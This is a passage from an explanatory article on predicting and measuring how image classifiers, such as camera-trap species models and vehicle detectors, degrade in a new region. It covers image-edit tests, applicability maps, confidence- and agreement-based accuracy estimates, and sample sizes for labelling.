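On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 74.1% to 93.5% when an exact background swap was available, but only to 80.0% with edits from an image generator. The main weakness was the editing, since only 14–43% of the generated edits that passed another model's check had changed the type of background. A developer who trusted that check could conclude that a classifier ignores scenery when the scenery had hardly changed.

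Training a model to ignore one misleading cue can also make it more vulnerable to another. Alavi trained a model to ignore the background in a version of the bird images where both backgrounds and watermarks could mislead. Its accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, because the background had been helping to counteract the watermark. Accuracy on the worst combination still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Developers should therefore rerun all the edits, including combinations of them, after each repair.

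Researchers can also generate whole scenes that their training data lacks. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) made 5,453 artificial aerial images to test vehicle detectors in nine kinds of scene. They trained three types of detector on each of three datasets. Urban scenes were a weak point for all nine resulting detectors, industrial scenes for seven and deserts for two.

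The researchers then added about 2,000 real images of each weak scene type to the training data. Eight of the nine detectors improved clearly, by up to 13.4 points. But these gains were measured on generated images, so they don't show how much the detectors improved on real ones. People also had to check the vehicle boxes that other models proposed for the generated images, since only 58.5% were good enough to approve.

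The same approach could produce images of a moose on red soil or a kangaroo on a Swedish road. But a generator trained mostly on photographs of standing kangaroos may draw a hopping one badly, and a developer who has never seen a kangaroo hop might not notice.

### Warning signs during training

In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (October 2026), Monin looked for signs of future failure in the training process. Monin trained small networks to sort handwritten digits into two groups, 0–4 and 5–9. One coloured pixel in the corner of every training image revealed the correct group. For the new "region", Monin used the same kind of images without the pixel.

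In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together before a lasting gap opened. Monin tried to predict the gap from nine measurements of training on the home images, including the network's error, its confidence and the size of each adjustment. For each measurement, the predictor used the latest value and the average, variability and trend over the last 100 training steps. It estimated whether a lasting gap of more than five percentage points would begin within the next 200 steps.

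The predictor was right 74% of the time on withheld runs, and 72% and 71% on two new batches. Half of the test cases came shortly before a gap, so guessing would score 50%. A predictor given only the length of training so far also scored 50%. On runs where no gap appeared, the full predictor gave a false alarm 3% of the time on average. Without the recent history, that rate was at least 75%.

The signal carried over only partly to a different type of network. Accuracy fell to 58% with all nine measurements but was 65% with only those based on the network's confidence and the spread of its probabilities.

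This result is encouraging, but the problem was very simple. The networks were tiny, the pixel matched the answer perfectly, and the predictor learned from earlier runs that had failed in the same known way. Monin also left out runs that failed too early to provide enough history. A developer preparing for a first move to Australia would have no comparable record of failures to train the predictor on.

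Because the predictor uses only home data, it would give the same warning whether the model was meant for use in Norway or Australia. It could at best show that a model is becoming fragile, and the developer would still need to work out where that matters.

### Mapping where the training data applies

Ecologists often use measurements from a few sites to predict, for example, soil properties across a continent. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed a method that takes into account the region where such a model will be used. It maps the "area of applicability", where the model's error should, on average, be about the same as in its tests.

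They describe each place by variables such as temperature and rainfall. They put these on a common scale and give more weight to those that matter more to the model. For a new place, they find the distance d to the most similar training point and divide it by the average distance between training points, d̄:

dissimilarity index = d / d̄

In their example, the nearest point is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. They then calculate the same index for each training point, ignoring other points in its test group, and set the limit at the value that 95% of the training points fall below. *waywiser* (2023), a software package for checking such models, describes a different limit from the 2021 journal version: the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

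Meyer and Pebesma tried the method in 972 simulations where they knew the right answer everywhere. Inside the area, the actual error was on average almost the same as the error in testing, but outside it the error was considerably higher.

One unusual training point can make a whole landscape look covered. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this by counting how many training points lie within the limit. For camera traps, the count would distinguish a habitat with one camera from a habitat with fifty.

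The method is attractive because climate and vegetation maps already cover almost every destination. But a camera-trap model uses pixels, and two places with the same rainfall can have very different animals. The closest work on image models seems to be *OT on the Map* (2026), which measures differences between countries using both the content and locations of photographs, and draws "applicability maps" from the results. These differences were strongly related to how well models transferred, but the approach needs photographs from the destination. No one seems to have published a test of the area of applicability on a camera-trap classifier.

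A model can also be inaccurate on images that are similar to its training data. In the original deer example, every combination of animal and ground occurs in the home images, including deer on rock. If the developer described images by those two features, every image from the new region would have an exact match in the home images and a dissimilarity index of zero. The map would mark the region as safe, although the background model does no better than chance there.

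### Listing operating conditions and hazards

Car engineers take another approach and write down the conditions a system can handle. The international standard ISO 34503 groups these conditions under scenery, such as road type; the environment, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, such as traffic.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. Engineers who follow it look for triggering conditions, such as low sun that dazzles a camera. A hop that makes an animal appear farther away than it is would clearly be another.

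Both kinds of analysis can include animals, but neither standard catalogues species and their movements. The entry "large animals may cross the road" is equally true in Sweden and Australia, so it would not reveal the kangaroo problem. Engineers also need to list what the software assumes about those animals.

### From moose to kangaroo, one assumption at a time

The table makes these comparisons for an imagined detector that was trained on moose and estimates distance from the position of an animal's feet. A developer could find the facts about kangaroos in a book. The last column shows whether each comparison would have predicted the distance fault that Volvo's David Pickett described.

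| Assumption | Moose | Kangaroo | Likely problem | Predicts the reported distance fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very tall and heavy | Smaller | The system misses the animal or misjudges its distance | No |
| Gait | Walks or runs on four legs | Hops on two | The system can't predict its path | Partly |
| Ground contact | Feet on or near the road | Feet well above the road in every hop | The animal appears too far away until it lands | **Yes** |
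| Outline | Long legs and a level body | Changes between crouching, standing and hopping | The system fails to recognise the animal | No |
| Habitat | Often northern forest | Often grassland or dry scrub | Unfamiliar scenery misleads the system | No |

A difference in size could cause a distance error, but not one that comes and goes with each hop. The gait comparison suggests the right answer but doesn't explain it. Only ground contact predicts both the direction and the timing of the error. The outline comparison predicts the separate recognition problem that Pickett also described.

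The developer could estimate the size of the error from the camera's height and the height of a hop, without any images from Australia.

The developer could run a simple check by editing a photograph of a moose at a known distance, raising the animal half a metre without changing its size, and seeing whether the estimated distance changes. The edited image would look odd, but it would directly test the assumption about the ground. Leaving out Norway or Finland would not test it, because moose keep their feet near the road there too.

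This exercise looks much easier in hindsight than it would have been at the time. The table has five rows, and one was chosen because the answer is already known. A list written in 2014 might have had 30 entries, including coat colour, group size, active hours and reactions to headlights. Kangaroos differ from moose in most of these ways, so anyone using the list would have expected many faults that nobody has reported.

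Writing the crucial row also requires knowing that the software uses the ground. If a network had learned that rule by itself, its developers would have had to discover it, perhaps by editing images, before they could write it down.

Magnusson's interview is the best evidence that some fragile cues can be spotted in advance. He identified the difference that later mattered, although he did not publicly predict the distance error. One success is still weak evidence, because nobody recorded the predictions that failed.

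In a fair trial, several engineers would write such lists and rank the items before anyone tested a model in the new region. Researchers could then count how many of the top predictions came true and how many faults no list included. No one seems to have published such a trial for animal detection.

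## Estimating accuracy from a first batch of images from the new region

Once cameras in a new region have taken some photographs, the developer can use them to estimate the model's accuracy there rather than rely on lists of assumptions. The photographs have no labels yet, so the developer can't count the model's mistakes. Several methods instead compare the model's answers on these photographs with its answers on labelled home images that it did not train on.

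### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the new images. This works if confidence matches accuracy in the new region, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Usually they are right less often. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) tested 12 ImageNet classifiers on other collections of images, including video frames and sketches. The estimate was wrong by 9.2 points on average, compared with 23 points for assuming that accuracy hadn't changed.

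A model may be overconfident at home too, and the developer can measure that. Guillory and colleagues therefore use the change in confidence, which they call the difference of confidences:

estimated accuracy = home accuracy − (average confidence at home − average confidence on new images)

This reduced the average error to 7.2 points. The error fell to 5.0 points when the researchers first used artificially damaged images to learn how much accuracy a model loses for a given drop in confidence. Even then, the estimate was off by 39 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that its creators chose because a classifier misclassified them.

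### Counting answers above a threshold

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count confident answers instead of averaging. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), chooses a threshold t on the home images so that

share of home images with confidence below t = home error rate

It then applies the same threshold to the new images:

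estimated error rate in the new region = share of new images with confidence below t

Suppose a model is 80% accurate at home, and 80% of its home answers have a confidence above 0.70. The threshold is then 0.70. On ten new images, its confidences are

0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.52, 0.43

Six of the ten images are above the threshold, so ATC gives an estimated accuracy of 60%. The average confidence is 74%. If the average at home was 88%, the difference of confidences gives an estimate of 80 − (88 − 74) = 66%. The ATC estimate means that about four of the ten answers are wrong, but not necessarily the four below the threshold. A real estimate would need far more than ten images.

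On natural variants of ImageNet, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 to 2.2 points, depending on the confidence measure, while the other two methods were off by about 6. All the methods did worse when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of a known class, as polar bears would be to a model trained only on brown bears. On one such set, ATC's error was 11.4 points, compared with 4.2 for familiar subtypes. A leopard with an unfamiliar coat could cause similar errors.

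### How a model can be confidently wrong

The estimate can be accurate even when the model uses a misleading cue. Garg and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a model uses two features. The stable feature always points to the right answer, though sometimes weakly, and the misleading feature usually points to it. The model makes mistakes only on images where the two conflict, and its least confident answers are also on those images. If conflicts become more common, errors and low-confidence answers increase in proportion, so ATC remains accurate. ATC can overestimate accuracy if the new region lacks the images in which the stable feature is strongest.

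In the earlier deer and ibex example, the stable cue is less reliable, because body shape is wrong in a fifth of images. The best home classifier follows the ground and is more confident when the body shape agrees:

| | Ground and shape agree | Ground and shape conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images at home | 74% | 26% |
| Share of images in the new region | 50% | 50% |
| Model's confidence | 97% | 69% |
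| Accuracy at home | 97% | 69% |
| Accuracy in the new region | 80% | 20% |

The model's true accuracy in the new region is 50%. Average confidence and difference of confidences both estimate it at 83%, and ATC estimates it at about 81% if it splits tied images at random. All three methods account for conflicts being more common, but none can account for the model's answers having become less reliable in both columns.

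More unlabelled images wouldn't help. In another new region, the ground might match the species in 80% of images and body shape might match it in only 50%. Every combination of ground and shape would be exactly as common there as in the first new region, so the unlabelled images would look the same. Yet the ground-following model would be 80% accurate instead of 50%. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about what has changed, no method can estimate accuracy correctly in every case.

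Real classifiers also make mistakes with high confidence, such as when a model labelled boar in Wakayama as deer. Any confidence threshold low enough to accept most correct labels would probably have accepted these mistakes too.

### Does a better score at home mean a better score elsewhere?

Another approach compares many models instead of examining one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained about 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on changed data. On many datasets, the points fell close to a line:

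Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(home accuracy) + b

Here a is the slope of the line and b is its offset. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, turning 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. On one remake of a standard set of small photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation between models (R² = 0.997).

The trend was weaker on iWildCam, where Miller and colleagues compared macro F1 at familiar and unseen cameras. R² was 0.88 for 66 models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for 63 models trained only on camera-trap images. The two groups followed different lines, so a developer who used the other group's line would get the wrong estimate. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small, also seemed to affect the trend for the pretrained models. The trend was less regular on a version of iWildCam that split training and test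 images differently.

The researchers suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may help a model work better with new camera positions. They did not test this directly, but it fits other evidence that better starting models improve scores at unseen cameras.

High accuracy in the home region can also be almost useless for predicting accuracy in a new one. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. Models that are more accurate at home can also be less accurate in the new region. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows this for data with noisy labels and irrelevant or shortcut features. It also happens in the deer example, without noisy labels, where the background model beats the shape model at home but loses to it in the new region.

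### Agreement between models

Fitting the accuracy line takes labelled images from the new region, which the developer doesn't have. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without them. They measure agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between neural networks usually followed nearly the same one. The method has three steps:

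1. Run several networks on the home images and the new images, and measure how often each pair agrees on each set.
2. Plot the pairs on the probit scale and fit a line, which gives a and b.
3. Put each network's home accuracy into the formula above to estimate its new accuracy.

Suppose the agreement line has a slope of 0.8 and an offset of −0.3, and a model is 90% accurate in its home region. The probit of 90% is 1.28, and 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 is about 0.73. Converting this back gives an estimated accuracy of 77% in the new region.

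A refined version also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new images. On seven of eight datasets with a clear trend, its average error was about two points or less. The developer doesn't have to train many networks, because copies saved at different stages of one training run worked nearly as well.

On iWildCam, however, the two lines did not match. The slope was 0.70 for accuracy and 0.41 for agreement, and R² was only 0.74 and 0.42. The average errors of the estimates were:

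| Method | Average error on iWildCam |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 4.5 points |
| Agreement line, refined version | 5.0 points |
| Difference of confidences | 5.0 points |
| Agreement itself used as the estimate | 7.4 points |
| ATC | 12.1 points |

ATC was the worst method here, although it did well on ImageNet. The 4.5 points for average confidence is slightly optimistic, because Baek and colleagues ran each confidence method with and without temperature scaling and reported the better result, which a user without labels couldn't identify.

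The agreement method has a built-in check, because a developer can see from unlabelled images whether the pairs fall on a line. On iWildCam, the poor fit would have been a warning.

The check fails if all the models rely on the same cue. Two models that tell deer from ibex by the ground give the same answer for every image, in the original region and the new one. Because they still agree perfectly, the developer would expect 90% accuracy in the new region when it is actually 50%. Something similar happened with the 50 copies of ResNet-50 in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment. Pairs agreed on 49% of the ObjectNet photographs, but the copies' average accuracy was 25.9%. On average, both copies in a pair can be right on at most 25.9% of the photographs, so pairs must have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 23%.

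Disagreement between two models is more conclusive than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong on each image where they disagree. Their error rates therefore add up to at least the share of images on which they disagree. The background and shape models disagree on half the images in the new region, so their average accuracy can't exceed 75%, and it is actually 65%. This limit holds for any region, but it doesn't show which model is failing.

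### Ten methods on 29 datasets

In the broadest comparison, *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Besides confidence and agreement, the methods used signals such as how evenly a model spreads its answers across the labels and whether an answer stays the same after small edits to the image. The datasets included damaged photographs, satellite images, chest X-rays and camera-trap images.

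They scored each method by how well it ranked models on the new data. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was exactly right, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the order was reversed. They counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7.

| Dataset | What changes | Effective methods | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Background or setting | 9 of 10 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
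| iWildCam | Camera location | 0 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| TerraInc | Camera location | 0 of 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Waterbirds | Background that usually matches the bird | 1 of 10 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

TerraInc consists of images from Beery and colleagues' camera traps in the American Southwest. Every method failed on both TerraInc and iWildCam, the other camera-trap dataset. The comparison tested how well the methods rank models, which is harder than estimating accuracy when the models score similarly. The difference of confidences ranked models poorly on iWildCam, although its accuracy estimates for that dataset were off by only five points on average in Baek and colleagues' test.

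The methods also did badly on the three datasets with strong false associations between a category and another attribute: Waterbirds, a set of faces in which blond hair went with being female, and a set of chest X-rays. At most one method worked on each. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models are too confident about the exceptions, for example when they label blond men as not blond.

To check whether testing on such a narrow group caused the failures, the researchers ranked models on one category at a time, using photographs and drawings without strong false associations. Five methods had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their conclusion that the false associations cause the failures, but the check used different images, so something else about the original datasets could have contributed.

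These methods succeeded on NICO++, which shows that a change of background alone doesn't always make them fail. Yu and colleagues think the relation between image and label changes little in that dataset, even though the scenery varies widely. Camera-trap images may be harder because particular species tend to appear in particular scenery and the mix of species changes from camera to camera.

The species mix also complicates attempts to improve on confidence. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can be confident while using only a few labels, and they get better estimates by also measuring how widely its predictions are spread across labels. But if a camera photographs mostly deer, a good model should label most images "deer". Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can struggle when some classes are far more common than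 others, and their preferred measure had a correlation of only 0.10 on iWildCam in Yu and colleagues' test.

Most of these tests also assume that the model has a label for every object in the images. If the label set doesn't cover a fifth of the animals in a new region, accuracy can't exceed 80%, however confident the model is.

Jeon and colleagues tested whether ecologists can use average confidence to decide if a released model is good enough for a new camera. Across the 546 cameras in StreamTrap, BioCLIP 2's average confidence correlated only moderately with its accuracy, and many cameras didn't fit the pattern. The researchers conclude that confidence alone can't reliably predict how well the model will do at a new camera.

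### Labelling a small sample

A person can settle much of this uncertainty by labelling some of the new images. If a model answers a share p of n independent, randomly chosen images correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the model classifies 80% of 200 images correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 80% ± 5.5 points. Unlike an estimate based on the model's confidence scores, this interval doesn't depend on why the model makes mistakes.

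It does depend on the images being independent, and frames from the same burst are not. If the model gets one frame wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too. For groups of m images with a correlation of ρ between the results within a group, the effective number of images is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 200 images come in bursts of four with a correlation of 0.8 within each burst, they are equivalent to about 59 independent images (200/3.4), and the interval widens to about ±10 points. Labelling one frame from each of 200 bursts would avoid this without requiring more labels.

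Images from the same camera can also be correlated because they share a background. The table assumes 80% accuracy and one frame per burst in the last two rows. The correlation of 0.1 within a camera is invented.

| The 200 labelled images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| All independent | ±5.5 points |
| 50 bursts of four frames, correlation 0.8 | ±10.2 points |
| 10 cameras with 20 frames each, correlation 0.1 | ±9.4 points |
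| 50 cameras with 4 frames each, correlation 0.1 | ±6.3 points |

Labeling a few images from many cameras is better than labeling many images from a few cameras. Miller and colleagues saw a related effect when they filled a test set with edited copies of a few photographs. Models with the same score on the original data then varied much more in their scores on the changed data.

The sample also has to be random. An estimate based only on images that the model was unsure about, which experts check anyway, can be too low. In Wakayama, the model was far less accurate on the images that selective prediction would send to experts than it was overall.

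### Rare species

Unless it is large, a random sample will contain too few images of a rare species to estimate accuracy on that species well. If a species appears in 1% of images, 200 independent images will contain two on average, and there is a 13% chance that they will contain none. Finding 50 would take about 5,000 images. Jeon and colleagues set aside any species with fewer than ten images in a period because they could not have measured its accuracy reliably.

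The developer can instead sample more heavily from the images likely to show a rare species. Suppose a model labels 100 of 10,000 images as leopards. Someone checks all 100 and finds that 90 are right, so the precision is 90%. Any leopards the model missed are among the other 9,900 images, so the person checks 300 of those at random and finds no leopards.

For a run like this with no misses, the rule of three gives an upper limit. If the true rate of misses is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent images is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit is

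r ≤ 3/n

With 300 images, the limit is 1%. That is up to 99 leopards in 9,900 images, so the model could have missed more leopards than it found, with recall anywhere from about 48% to 100%. To show that recall was at least 90%, someone would need to check about 3,000 images and find no leopards.

A better plan is to look first at images where "leopard" was one of the model's lower-ranked labels, and at images from cameras where people have recorded leopards before, because these probably contain more of the missed leopards. Someone still needs to check a random sample of the remaining images, because when the model confidently labels a black leopard as something else, "leopard" may not be among its top five labels.

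A sample that over-represents rare species can give a misleading overall accuracy unless the results are weighted by each group's share of the region's images. If the model is 90% accurate on common species and 40% accurate on rare ones, its accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of each is 65%. If rare species make up only 5% of the region's images, its overall accuracy there is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%.

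### When labels are worth the cost

If labelling an image takes ten seconds, 200 images take about 33 minutes. For a single project, labelling them is usually better than making a more elaborate estimate from unlabelled images. The resulting interval is about as wide as the typical errors of the better unlabelled methods on iWildCam, but the user can calculate its width in advance and narrow it by labelling more images.

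Even 30 independent, randomly chosen images can reveal a serious failure. Suppose a developer expects 90% accuracy and decides to investigate if fewer than 24 answers are right. If accuracy has fallen to 50%, as in the deer example, the chance of missing the problem is less than one in a thousand. If accuracy is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. All three confidence methods put accuracy in the deer example above 80%, an error that five minutes of labelling would correct.

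In a large network, labelling 200 images at each of 546 cameras would take about 300 hours, while a computer can calculate confidence and agreement between models for every image with almost no extra work. It makes sense to use these measures to decide which cameras to check first, starting with those where confidence has dropped sharply or where differently trained models disagree. Some labels should still go to randomly chosen cameras where both measures look normal, because these measures can miss errors made with high confidence.

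Unlabelled estimates are least suitable where one kind of mistake is especially harmful. If a feeder must not give contraceptive bait to red squirrels, its developer could see high average confidence from the model and still know almost nothing about how often it would make that mistake. By the rule of three, showing that this error rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent visits by red squirrels without a mistake.
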